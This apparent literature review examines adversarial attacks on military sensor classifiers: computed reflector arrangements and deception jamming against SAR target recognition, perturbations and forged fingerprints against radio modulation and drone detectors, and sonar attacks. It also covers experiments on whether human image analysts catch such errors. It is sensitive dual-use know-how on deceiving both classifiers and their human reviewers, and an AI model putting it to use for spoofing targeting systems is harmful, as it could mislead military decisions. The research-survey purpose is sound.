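The random arrangement served as a control. It had as many reflectors as the main experiment and covered the same range of directions, yet it rarely changed the label. The classifier's errors therefore depend mostly on the exact arrangement of the added bright points rather than their presence alone. This makes a reviewer's job harder, because two chips with four added points each might look equally odd to a person even though the classifier mislabels only one.

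The main result of this simulation assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the classifier, the radar's technical specifications, and radar images of the vehicle from all sides. When the program had an image only every 90 degrees, the fooling rate fell to 37.0%. Knowledge of the classifier mattered less in some cases. Arrangements computed for AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, though they fooled a third, MobileNetV2, less often. The classifiers had also trained on some of the chips used in the experiment.

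The simulation adds one image to another, so it ignores radar energy that bounces between the vehicle's hull and a reflector. These bounces are not always negligible, as the tank with three gun barrels showed. The simulation also ignores that part of the vehicle may hide a reflector from the radar, so it may overstate how often the reflectors are visible. If the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings, the arrangement no longer matches the one the program computed, and somebody may have to readjust the reflectors.

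Only a flight test could show how much these omissions matter. Lemeire and colleagues state that the literature contains no validated flight test of a complete attack, with real reflectors, an airborne radar and a classifier that labels the resulting image. The separate parts are less speculative, and the formula they use for a single reflector's echo agrees closely with measurements. It is still unknown whether a carefully computed arrangement would work if the crew positioned the reflectors slightly wrong, the ground was uneven and the aircraft did not fly perfectly straight.

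### Whether a person would notice

Ye and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, and Lemeire and colleagues both start from the observation that people find SAR images hard to read. Ye and colleagues conclude that the added scatterers are imperceptible, so a reviewer would see nothing unusual if they are right. Lemeire and colleagues conclude that an attacker has less need to be subtle. Their argument also allows for a reviewer who sees the extra points but doesn't know what they mean.

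Researchers could separate the two by showing trained readers a mixture of altered and unaltered chips and asking first whether anybody had added something, and then what the vehicle was. If the scatterers are imperceptible, readers should do no better than chance on the first question. The argument about subtlety could still hold if readers answered the first question well but the second poorly. Both studies tested only classifiers, not human readers.

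Both papers give some reason to doubt that the points are invisible. Ye and colleagues designed their software to highlight suspicious pixels so that a person could compare them with the picture, which would be little help if no one could see the scatterers. Lemeire and colleagues set the brightness of a reflector facing the radar at half that of the vehicles' brightest pixels, on average, and call such points "conspicuous". A point that bright should stand out against grass or shadow, but on the vehicle, among other bright points, it may look like another corner of the hull.

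Seeing the bright points would help a reviewer only if they reliably indicated tampering, but unaltered SAR images also contain many misleading features. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* gives the example of a bridge that appears as several parallel bright lines because the echoes reach the radar by several routes. A viewer can easily mistake it for several narrow bridges. An experienced reviewer would know about this effect and might therefore accept a few unexplained bright points on a tank.

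### False objects and false scenes

Reflectors change how a real object looks, while deception jamming can add a false object or cover a real one with false landscape. A jammer on the ground receives the radar's pulses, modifies them and sends them back. To put a false object at a chosen place, it has to shift the phase from pulse to pulse as a real object there would.

Mistakes in imitating the echoes leave traces in the image that a viewer might in principle notice. *A Multi-Feature Fusion Performance Evaluation Method for SAR Deception Jamming* (2025) sorts these mistakes into three kinds. If the jammer's estimate of the radar's speed or signal is wrong, the false object comes out blurred or in the wrong place. If its power is wrong, the object is too bright or too faint for its surroundings. Differences in the flight path or viewing angle can stretch or bend the false object.

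Unlike the research on reflectors, the same study includes a test with a real jammer. In July 2024, the researchers flew a drone with a SAR over the Yanqing area of Beijing at a height of 450 metres. They recorded the scene once without jamming, then repeated the flight with a jammer on the ground that imitated buildings from the first image. The second image contained false buildings, which the researchers judged relatively similar to the real ones. The jammer had measured the radar's main settings with errors below 1%, so the test shows what is possible under good conditions.

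### Scores that stand in for a viewer

Researchers want to know whether a false object looks convincing, and expert panels are expensive and hard to repeat. Many therefore compute a score from the image. A common choice is the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] ÷ [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

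The index was made for ordinary images, and speckle can lower its score even when two images look the same to a person. For example, if each pixel's graininess in a patch of grass is unrelated to its neighbour's, shifting the patch sideways by one pixel leaves the average and variance unchanged, but the covariance between the original and shifted patches drops to about zero, and so does the score. A person would see the same grass in both. Han, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of Jamming Effect on SAR*, proposed a modified version of the index for jammed radar images. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Deceptive Jamming Effect on SAR Based on Visual Consistency*, based their evaluation on what they call visual consistency.

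The meaning of the score also depends on the comparison image. *Performance evaluation of deceptive and noise jamming on SAR focused image* uses structural similarity and a correlation coefficient to compare a scene with and without jamming. A low score means that the jamming changed the picture a lot, which is the purpose of noise jamming but a poor measure of whether a false object is believable. Comparing the false object with the real one it imitates is a better test, since a high score means a faithful copy. A reviewer usually has neither comparison image and must judge the jammed picture alone. Even a perfect copy of an aircraft, which would score high for fidelity, would look suspicious in the middle of a forest.

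*A Multi-Feature Fusion Performance Evaluation Method for SAR Deception Jamming* tries to bring such scores closer to expert judgement. It multiplies three measures: how close the edges of the false object are to those of the original, how similar the two images are in brightness and smoothness, and how well their textures match. One low value therefore makes the final score low. For example, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.24, whereas their average is 0.7.

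In simulations, slight stretching that people would barely notice sharply reduced structural similarity, while the combined score stayed fairly stable. When a false object was far too bright, the combined score fell and structural similarity hardly changed. The researchers present this as agreement with human judgement, but in these simulations they compared the scores only with their own descriptions of how the images look, not with numerical ratings. Their reasoning is plausible, and structural similarity is too sensitive to tiny shifts, but these results are weak evidence that the new combined score predicts an expert's judgement.

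Zhu and colleagues went further and collected ratings. In *Convex-Decomposition-Based Evaluation of SAR Scene Deception Jamming Oriented to Detection* (2025), they inserted false trees, buildings and aircraft into real SAR scenes at twelve levels of strength. Experts rated 360 of the resulting images from 1 (completely exposed) to 5 (completely concealed), according to how well the jammed area blended into its surroundings. The researchers then chose the weights of a score D so that it matched the ratings as closely as possible:

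D = 0.23(1 − D₁) + 0.23(1 − D₂) + 0.13·D₃ + 0.41(1 − D₄)

D₁, D₂ and D₄ measure how much the jammed area differs from the background in brightness, texture and graininess, and D₃ measures how well the edges match. All four run from 0 to 1, and a higher combined score, D, means better concealment. For example, D is 0.64 when the differences are 0.2 in brightness, 0.3 in texture and 0.5 in graininess, and the edge match is 0.7.

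Graininess received the largest weight, although the researchers class it as a non-visual feature and fitted the weights to ratings of what experts saw. They say it matters because adding false echoes to true ones smooths the speckle. Suppose the brightness of a patch of ground varies by 20% around its average, and the false echoes are equally strong and vary independently by the same amount. If the two brightnesses add, the average doubles but the variation grows only by a factor of √2, so the relative variation falls to about 14%. The jammed areas in the simulated images were smoother.

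A real jammer might not leave this trace. A radar adds the echoes, with their phases, before it computes brightness. Adding two fully developed speckle patterns in this way produces a third that is just as grainy. The smoothing may come from how the researchers modelled the jamming, in which case a reviewer looking for unusually smooth patches would be looking for the wrong thing.

Zhu and colleagues also compared D with a neural network's detection rate. The network detected all the jamming when D was below 0.4, and each increase of 0.1 above that level lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. At a D of 0.64, it would detect about three-quarters of the jamming. The abstract describes jamming below 0.4 as undetectable, but the results show the reverse. Experts' ratings went into D, but no person took part in the detection test, so these rates do not measure how often people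 detect jamming.

The ratings do not measure detection, because the experts judged how well a jammed area blended in rather than searching for jamming in images that might contain none. All 360 images contained jamming, so the researchers could not calculate a false alarm rate or d′, which depends on it. Before averaging the ratings, they discarded those that deviated by more than one point, which hides some of the disagreement among experts. They also used the ratings to choose the weights, so an independent test of the score would require new images and preferably new experts.

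Studies of pixel noise also use stand-ins for human viewers. In *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, Su, Quan and Cai (2025) sought a compromise between fooling classifiers and what they call visual concealment. They measured concealment with LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and used object-detection software to find the point where the changes became noticeable. At their preferred compromise, classification accuracy fell to 28.81%, with an LPIPS value of 0.407, where zero means no difference. The developers of LPIPS tuned it to people's judgements of ordinary photographs. Everyday visual knowledge transfers poorly to radar, so the score may not reflect which changes a radar reader would notice.

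### From a classifier's errors to a reviewer's

Simulation is a good way to study the classifiers themselves. Researchers can test thousands of image chips with and without an alteration, compare networks under identical conditions and include controls such as the randomly arranged reflectors. They can also test whether a defence against one kind of alteration works against another, as Peng and colleagues did in 2022. These experiments require no flights, but their results are only as good as the model of the radar.

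In a system with a human reviewer, the share of chips that get through with a wrong label depends on both the fooling rate and how often the reviewer rejects wrong labels. Suppose that reflectors fool the classifier on 69.1% of the chips it would otherwise have labeled correctly, and that every wrong label goes to a reviewer. If the reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong labels, about 7% of those chips get through with a wrong label. If the reviewer rejects 10%, about 62% do. The simulations give no reason to prefer either rejection rate, and none of the image scores measures how often a reviewer rejects a wrong label. Later sections cover experiments with people.

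The fooling rate also counts all wrong labels equally, whether a T-72 tank is labeled as a T-62 or as a bulldozer. Peng and colleagues (2024) report that the wrong labels in such attacks are not random and seem to follow the structure of the object, so confusions between similar vehicles may be common. A reviewer would find confusions like the T-62 label hard to catch, though that label still correctly identifies the vehicle as a tank. The bulldozer label would be easier to catch, but in a system that sends only suspected military targets for confirmation, the image may never reach the reviewer.

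## Computer experiments with altered radio signals and sonar

Researchers can check whether an altered radar image looks like the original. Nobody reads raw I/Q samples, so people who study radio classifiers have had to find other ways to describe how well an attacker has hidden a change.

Some of these classifiers identify a signal's modulation. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) explain that a military force that intercepts an enemy transmission needs to know the modulation before it can recover the message. Jammers can use the label too. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller imagine a jammer that waits for binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), a two-phase scheme that many transmitters use for the opening of each packet. The jammer's opponent would want the classifier to mistake such signals for something else. Other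 classifiers identify the individual transmitter from its manufacturing flaws.

### Why "looks unchanged" does not carry over

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller wrote in 2019 that radio research had no definition of an imperceptible perturbation. Other researchers were already working without one. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) studied a transmitter that alters its own signal so that an eavesdropper can't identify the modulation. They wrote that they were "not concerned with the visual similarity" of the original and altered signals. They kept the change small only so that the intended receiver could still read the message. In 2020, Wong and colleagues wrote that perceptibility in radio is "machine defined, not human defined".

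Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual-Domain Constraints* that noise and interference change a waveform on its way to the receiver, so visual inspection cannot measure how well a perturbation is hidden. As with jammed radar images, a reviewer has no clean copy for comparison.

### Power relative to signal or noise

The commonest substitute compares powers, in decibels:

perturbation-to-signal ratio = 10·log₁₀(perturbation power ÷ signal power)

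A ratio of −10 dB means the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, −20 dB a hundredth and −30 dB a thousandth. The perturbation-to-noise ratio instead divides the perturbation's power by the noise power. Zhang and colleagues repeat a convention that a perturbation is imperceptible if it has less power than the noise, which means this ratio is below 0 dB.

Wen and colleagues tested signals 18 dB above the noise with perturbations 20 dB below the signal. The perturbations were therefore 2 dB below the noise, with 0.63 times its power, so they count as imperceptible.

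Suppose software draws this signal as a spectrogram with 256 colours covering 80 dB, or about 0.3 dB per colour, and the noise and the perturbation both spread evenly over the band. At the signal's own frequencies, the perturbation adds at most about 0.04 dB, much less than one colour step. At the quiet frequencies beside it, the power rises by 10·log₁₀(1.63) = 2.1 dB, or seven steps. A person could miss even this rise, because noise varies by more than 5 dB from one cell to the next. Averaging a thousand quiet cells reduces that variation to less than 0.2 dB, so a detector that did this would easily find the rise if it had the normal noise level for comparison.

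Limiting a perturbation's power therefore mostly limits what an energy detector can find. Whether a person can see the perturbation depends on where its energy falls and what the software displays.

### Bit errors at the intended receiver

The bit error rate is the share of a message's bits that the receiver decodes wrongly. If the perturbation is too strong, this rate rises and the intended receiver notices the damaged messages. Hameed and colleagues use the bit error rate to limit the perturbation, as do Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller.

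If a hostile transmitter disguises its own signal, the damaged messages arrive at the hostile side's receiver. The reviewer works for the side listening in and doesn't know which bits are correct. A low bit error rate means the disguise did not spoil the enemy's communications, but a person studying the signal might still find it odd.

A powerful attack can also cause few bit errors. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) concerns systems that work out what people in a room are doing from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. In a live radio test, the researchers altered a training sequence in the transmission with a perturbation only 4 dB below the signal, or about 40% of its power. The network still delivered 99.7% of the data packets, and the average bit error rate was 0.0003. If the errors had been spread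 evenly over packets of 8,000 bits, only (1 − 0.0003)⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 9%, would have arrived without an error, so the errors must have clustered in a few packets. A user of the network would have noticed almost nothing, although the perturbation was far stronger than those in most studies of modulation.

### Statistical distance

A stricter standard asks how well any detector could tell two kinds of signal apart. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

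D(Q₀‖Q₁) = Σ Q₀(y)·ln[Q₀(y) ÷ Q₁(y)]

Q₀ and Q₁ are the probabilities of receiving the data y in the two cases, and D is zero when they are identical. *Optimal Routing and Link Configuration for Covert Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2024) uses D to limit the chance that an opponent notices a hidden transmission, and *Stealth Signals* (2025) does the same for several listeners at once. If the two cases are equally likely, every detector's probability of error P_E satisfies

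P_E ≥ ½ − ½·√(D/2)

The same inequality applies if Q₀ describes unaltered signals and Q₁ altered ones. When D is 0.02, even the best detector is wrong at least 45% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. A person at a display cannot do better, by the data-processing inequality. Of the three standards, only this one also limits what a human reviewer could notice.

The protection weakens as recordings accumulate, because the divergences of independent recordings add up. Fifty recordings at 0.02 each give a D of 1, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 45% to about 15%. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller found a similar effect when they compared altered and unaltered signals by the ratio of peak to average power, which differs between modulations. For one complicated modulation, a sample of 50 signals gave a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of a difference, while a sample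 of 200 gave 0.014. A detector that can combine many signals therefore has an advantage over a reviewer who must judge them one at a time.

Some researchers train a neural network to stand in for the detector. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks on a radio link that uses neural networks to encode and decode messages. One network produces perturbations while another is trained to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones. The researchers also adjust the attackers' power, because stray interference from several attackers at once could alert a receiver. If the second network cannot distinguish the signals, that is useful evidence that the attack is hard to detect, but it is a weaker guarantee than a small D because another detector might succeed.

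### What recent studies mean by "imperceptible"

The field has still not settled on one definition of "imperceptible". *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) calls perturbations "imperceptible to humans" but limits them with a mathematical norm, a measure of their overall size. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) also describes the perturbations it defends against as small and imperceptible. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) plots a clean and an altered waveform, observes that they almost overlap, and concludes that the decoder will not detect the attack. This argument is weak because a machine may easily measure a difference too small to see in a plot.

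*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) also uses a plot as evidence. Several attacks made a classifier label a frequency-modulated (FM) signal as 64-QAM, a digital scheme with 64 combinations of phase and amplitude, yet the plotted amplitudes looked almost the same as the originals. The study presents this as a difficulty for the defence, but it could help a human reviewer. An FM signal has a steady amplitude, apart from noise and fading, while a 64-QAM signal moves among nine amplitude levels. If the plot still looks like FM, a trained person has a good reason to reject the label.

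Reviewers would find it harder to catch a false label when it belongs to the same modulation family as the true one. They might need a constellation plot, for example, to tell a four-phase signal from an eight-phase one. Wong and colleagues report that an attacker also needs a weaker perturbation to cause this kind of error than to move a label between families, such as from analogue to digital.

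Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, computed perturbations against a neural network and found that they also lowered the accuracy of other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees. Wong and colleagues infer from similar results that the perturbations change signal properties that many methods rely on. If so, a person might be able to detect the changes with the right plot or measurement, though neither work tests this.

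### Results from stored signals

Wen and colleagues used simulated signals of 26 modulation types. With perturbations 20 dB below the signal, four established attacks changed 92% to 98% of the labels that the classifier had got right. The researchers then added a filter that kept only the signal's band, as a real receiver would. The filter removed 25% to 31% of the perturbation's power relative to the signal's, yet the share of changed labels fell to between 41% and 45%. Their own attack, which keeps its energy inside the signal's band, changed 93% of the labels before filtering and 90% after.

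The filter also affects what a reviewer could see. The four older attacks spread energy into the quiet frequencies, where a spectrogram drawn before the filter might show a raised background. A spectrogram drawn after the filter would leave out that evidence. The newer attack puts little energy there. Wen and colleagues describe its waveform as visually smoother, based on their own reading of a plot.

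*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that identifies transmitters from their radio signals. The signals were recorded in an office from ten small LoRa transmitters (LoRa is a low-power radio system for sensors), two metres from the receiver. The network identified the right transmitter 97.6% of the time. Adding a perturbation 30 dB below the signal to the processed spectrogram in software reduced accuracy to 5.2%, about half the rate expected from guessing. Random noise of the same power barely changed accuracy.

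That attack needed full knowledge of the network and a new perturbation for every packet. Ma and colleagues also tested a single perturbation, computed in advance from other transmitters and networks. It caused errors on 81.7% of packets in one of their more realistic settings. All these tests used real recordings, but the researchers added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input, so they do not show that a transmitter could produce the same change through the air.

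Ma and colleagues call the clean and altered spectrograms "visually indistinguishable", which is probably true. But a reviewer could hardly have identified the transmitter even from the clean spectrogram, so confirming the label would mostly mean trusting the classifier.

### Results with radio hardware

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) came closer to real transmission. They attacked a system that checks whether a message came from an Iridium communications satellite by comparing its fingerprint with stored examples. To avoid the risk of breaking broadcasting rules, they used recorded satellite messages, cables between two radios, and a device that imitates the fading and reflections of a radio path. Interference at a thousandth of the signal's power was enough to cause an error rate of 50%, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no decision. An operator would see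 genuine messages marked as suspect, and might reasonably blame the fingerprinting system and start to ignore its warnings.

An attacker can also create a new signal instead of altering an existing one. In *Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026), software estimates eight hardware flaws of a Bluetooth device from its transmissions and builds them into a new signal that carries a message the attacker chooses. It is meaningless to ask whether this signal "looks unchanged" because it has no unaltered original.

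When the researchers fed these signals directly to a classifier that distinguished 12 devices, it attributed them to the imitated device more than 97% of the time. With 31 devices, the rate fell to roughly 40–50%. They then transmitted the signals over a cable and through the air, at distances of 1.5 and 7 metres. The success rate fell as the signal became weaker relative to the noise, but it came close to the rate for signals fed in directly once the researchers corrected for their own transmitter's flaws.

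An older method of adding perturbations succeeded about 63% of the time, and only with full access to the receiver and classifier. It also corrupted 14.63% of the bits, which the receiver would notice immediately. The receiver would get no such warning from the new signals. The classifiers that resisted these signals best used the change in phase from one sample to the next. The spectrogram that a reviewer usually sees doesn't show these phase changes.

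*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for signals transmitted over the air. These detectors turn radio recordings into spectrograms and use image-recognition software to draw a box around each drone's transmissions. The researchers placed drones that were switched on but not flying in an office, three, five and seven metres from the receiver. A separate transmitter repeated a short computed waveform, which reached the receiver about 10 dB weaker than the drone's signal.

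| Signals that the five detectors missed | Without the waveform | With the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that the attacker wanted to hide | 0.2% to 9.6% | 71.5% to 100% |
| Other drones | 1.1% to 14.7% | 2.9% to 18.3% |

The other drones serve as a control, because the detectors would have missed them too if the waveform had simply drowned out the band. In a separate test on stored recordings, random noise of the same power had a negligible effect. The office experiment covered only seven metres, in conditions far from those of a battlefield, but it shows that a computed perturbation can still work with real transmitters and reflections and imperfect timing.

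Gazit and colleagues chose the 10 dB limit as a compromise between hiding the drone and keeping the attack hard to detect, but nobody looked for the attack in the experiment. Even within the limit, the waveform could appear as a distinct pattern on a spectrogram. For example, if the drone's signal is 30 dB above the noise, a waveform 10 dB weaker is still 20 dB above the noise.

The drone's transmissions should also remain visible, because the attack adds a weaker signal without removing the stronger one. A person watching the whole spectrogram might well notice bursts that the detector had missed. But if people only confirm the system's detections, they will never review this drone's signal.

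### Sonar

There has been less research on sonar classifiers. For passive sonar, the sea makes attacks harder because sound reaches a microphone by several routes, including reflections from the surface and the bottom. At 1,500 metres a second, a route 1.5 metres longer delays the sound by a millisecond, which is half a cycle of a 500-hertz tone, so two equally strong copies of the tone would cancel. A perturbation that fools a classifier when software adds it to a recording may therefore change considerably as it travels through water.

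*Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) considers an attacker who cannot edit the recording and must send sound through the water. The wave equation, the standard mathematical description of how sound travels, determines what reaches the receiver. The study found sounds that made neural networks mislabel underwater signals, but left the search for one that would work regardless of background noise to later research. The water was simulated, and conditions in a harbour or shipping lane would be far less predictable.

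This experiment counted a wrong label from the network as success, so it does not show what an operator would hear. The ship's own noise might mask the added sound, or the sound might be an obvious hum. Passive sonar can also compare bearings, so if the sound came from a source some distance from the ship it was meant to disguise, an operator who searched in other directions could notice the source.

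Most of the work on side-scan sonar concerns changes to images. The review *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) describes an attack based on a model of how a matt surface reflects sound. The model ties the altered image to something the sensor could have recorded, much as radar research did when it moved from arbitrary pixel noise to simulated reflectors. The review also mentions a study of adversarial noise on sonar spectrograms.

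In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) attacked software that detects objects in side-scan sonar images from underwater vehicles. They compared small, computed changes to pixels across the image with patches, which alter one area, and then retrained the detector on altered images. Retraining modestly improved its robustness, by up to 1.85%. This figure applies only to the detector, not to people who might check its output. An operator would probably spot a patch more easily than faint changes across the whole image, especially if the patch had no matching shadow.

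Real side-scan images also contain faults, however. The review shows one with black lines where the sonar lost data, and describes such losses as a natural counterpart of adversarial noise, useful for training more robust software. An operator used to black lines might overlook a deliberate alteration that resembled them, just as a radar reader used to stray bright points might overlook a fake one.

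## Experiments with people reading radar images

Researchers have run a few experiments on how well people read SAR images, most with 10 to 25 participants. Some tested readers without software help, and others added cues, which are marks that software places on the display where a target may be. The results give a rough idea of how often a reviewer catches the software's mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer or the software.

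### Skill on unaltered images

A study by You and colleagues tested only students without radar training. Matzen and colleagues compared three groups of eight people: professional SAR analysts, staff who worked with SAR images about once a week (mostly radar engineers), and novices. Each person had up to 45 seconds to rate each of 20 image pairs, half of which contained a target, from 1 (sure there was no target) to 4 (sure there was one).

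One image in each pair was an ordinary SAR picture of the scene. The other was a coherent change detection image, which shows where the ground has changed. Software makes this image by comparing radar recordings of the same ground from different times, using phase, which an ordinary SAR picture leaves out. The targets were kinds that the analysts look for in their daily work.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time per pair | Time until first look at the target | Share of looks that fell near the target |
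|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 74.4% | 9.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 38.9% |
| Engineers and similar staff | 70.0% | 14.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 25.3% |
| Novices | 56.9% | 22.4 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 17.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. If each group made as many misses as false alarms, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 for the analysts, 1.05 for the engineers and 0.35 for the novices. The professional analysts were wrong about a quarter of the time on untampered images of the kind of target they search for every day.

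The analysts and engineers differed by only seven answers out of 160, which was not statistically significant, but the analysts were clearly faster. It seems that familiarity with SAR images accounts for most of the accuracy and that daily practice in searching them mostly improved speed. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

A second paper on the same experiment, Matzen, Haass and colleagues' *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, examines what drew people's eyes. The researchers used a program to predict which parts of an image would stand out, based on contrasts in brightness, colour and orientation, then checked whether people looked more at more conspicuous targets. Conspicuousness accounted for 71% of the variation between images in how much the novices looked at the target,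 compared with 52% for the engineers and only 2% for the analysts.

This comparison rests on only ten image pairs, but it fits the idea that analysts use experience to decide where to look. That could help against a spoofer, because an analyst is less likely than a novice to stare at a point just because it is bright. But an analyst is perhaps also less likely to examine something odd in a part of the image that rarely matters, which could help the spoofer. Matzen and colleagues expected analysts to ignore radar shadows, which they describe as conspicuous but of little use for this kind of search. Because a shadow's length is one of the few features that can expose a decoy of the wrong height, an analyst checking a suspected tank would have to examine shadows that it makes sense to ignore in other work.

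Accuracy also depends heavily on the scene. In *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007) tested image analysts under conditions as close as possible to their normal work. Background clutter and the contrast between the target and its surroundings accounted for most of the variation in how often the analysts detected a target. An adversary has some control over both, for example by choosing where to park a vehicle or place a decoy.

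### Cues that point to the wrong place

In 1995, the US Air Force parked three vehicles at sites in Florida and recorded them with a modified F-15 radar. The vehicles were a Soviet Scud missile launcher, a German truck that somewhat resembled it, and a Soviet communications van. The launcher was 13 metres long and took up about ten pixels in the images. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (1997), by See, Davis and Kuperman, used the images to test whether cues help people find the launcher.

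The 12 observers were volunteers from an air force base. None had operational experience with radar, although nine had taken part in earlier experiments with SAR images. They had more practice than Matzen and colleagues' novices, but the results may not hold for professional analysts who read such images every day.

Each observer completed 360 trials, viewing 180 images once with four cue boxes and once without. Every image contained the launcher, and observers had to click on it and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Real detection software placed the boxes on the four patches it scored highest. Observers could switch the boxes off or click outside them.

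The observers found the launcher 79% of the time both with and without boxes, and took about five and a half seconds either way. Their average confidence rose from 4.1 without boxes to 4.4 with them. At the site with scattered trees, where the task was hardest, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8, although accuracy was 63% without boxes and 62% with them. Because the observers saw the same images in both conditions, this is good evidence that the boxes made people more confident without making them more accurate.

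See and colleagues regard the added confidence as a benefit because crews have to make decisions in difficult conditions. It is more of a drawback for a reviewer who may be looking at spoofed data. If reviewers become more confident whenever software agrees with them, their confidence is a weaker sign to a commander that the answer is right.

In a third of the images with boxes, all four boxes marked background such as trees. In another third, two boxes marked the launcher and the truck, and in the rest, three boxes marked all three vehicles. The table compares these groups with the average for all images without boxes. The times are for correct answers only.

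| What the boxes marked | Open site | Treeline | Scattered trees | All sites | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 seconds | 4.1 |
| Background only | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 seconds | 3.9 |
| Launcher, truck and two patches of background | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 seconds | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles and one patch of background | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 seconds | 4.7 |

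See and colleagues conclude that cues that are all false are worse than no cues. When all the cues were false, accuracy fell from 79% to 71% overall, and from 80% to 61% at the treeline. The open site doesn't fit this conclusion. Accuracy there rose to 100% with false cues and fell to 86% with correct cues, when boxes marked every vehicle, for no obvious reason.

A more likely reason is that the groups contained different images. The row without boxes covers all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers 60. Detection software tends to miss vehicles that blend into the background, and people may find those vehicles hard to see whether or not there is a box elsewhere in the image. The observers had also viewed those 60 images without boxes, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but the published analysis uses the average for all 180. False cues may well have misled people, but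 the experiment doesn't establish how much of the drop they caused.

Under either explanation, a second look by a person may not catch the software's errors. At two of the three sites, people did worst on the images where the software had failed.

Hesitation might be a warning sign. When the boxes marked only background, correct answers took 8.3 seconds on average, compared with 5.5 without boxes. Among the scattered trees, they took 14.5 seconds, compared with 8.6 without boxes. Confidence was also much lower than when the boxes marked the launcher (3.9 against 4.7), but not significantly lower than without boxes. A system could record how long a reviewer takes and send slow or unsure decisions to a colleague.

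This would work best when the image contradicts the cue. In the experiment, the false boxes were on trees and the real launcher was elsewhere in the image, so observers had to reject the boxes and search for themselves. If the box were on a good decoy, the reviewer would see what the cue had led them to expect, and might answer as quickly and confidently as if the cue were correct.

Observers could be overconfident even when the software had marked the target. With boxes on both the launcher and the truck among the scattered trees, they were right only 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 4.3. Many may have chosen the truck, which was nine metres long and also had a box.

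See and colleagues also review older work on how many false cues people can tolerate. In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and colleagues, operators picked the right target 67% of the time without help, and did no better with software that produced three false cues per image. They were right 90% of the time with one false cue per image and 93% with none. In a 1980 experiment by Fulkerson, participants found more than four false cues distracting but felt uneasy when there were very few. These results suggest that an adversary who can trigger many false cues could cancel the software's benefit even if reviewers reject most of them.

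### Accepting or rejecting a cue

*An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008) used a task much closer to a reviewer's job. At the University of Haifa in Israel, 25 people with military experience of reading SAR images examined 72 scenes, each containing 10 to 18 vehicles. They had to mark three types of combat vehicle (the T-62 tank, the BMP-2 and the BTR-60) and ignore bulldozers and trucks. They gained a point for every correct choice and lost one for every wrong one.

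Red ellipses around some vehicles imitated the output of automatic target recognition software. The researchers set the error rates so that 80% of the ellipses surrounded real targets and 80% of the targets had an ellipse. They told the analysts that about 80% of the ellipses were correct and that they should examine every vehicle, with or without one.

Five of the 25 participants performed so poorly that the researchers decided they had only a superficial knowledge of SAR targets and left them out of the analysis. That is reasonable in a study of experts, but the results therefore describe the better four-fifths of a group that already had relevant experience. If a military unit's reviewers are as mixed as the original group, they will do worse than the participants who were analyzed.

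The remaining 20 analysts marked 79% of the targets and about 27% of the bulldozers and trucks, which gives a d′ of 1.4. These rates were close to those of the simulated software, so the researchers checked whether the analysts were copying it. The analysts were not, since they accepted 84% of the correctly cued targets but about 40% of the bulldozers and trucks with false cues. They accepted these false cues even though nobody had disguised the vehicles.

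The cues did seem to influence them. Four-fifths of the targets had a cue, so if x is the share of uncued targets that the analysts marked,

0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × x = 0.79

and x is about 0.59. An analyst was therefore much more likely to mark a target with an ellipse around it (84%) than one without (59%). The analysts also accepted cued bulldozers and trucks more often than uncued ones, since the rate for both together was only 27%. Assuming that the cued and uncued vehicles were equally hard to recognise, the ellipses made people readier to call anything a target. The experiment had no condition without cues, so it cannot show whether the analysts would have done better or worse on their own.

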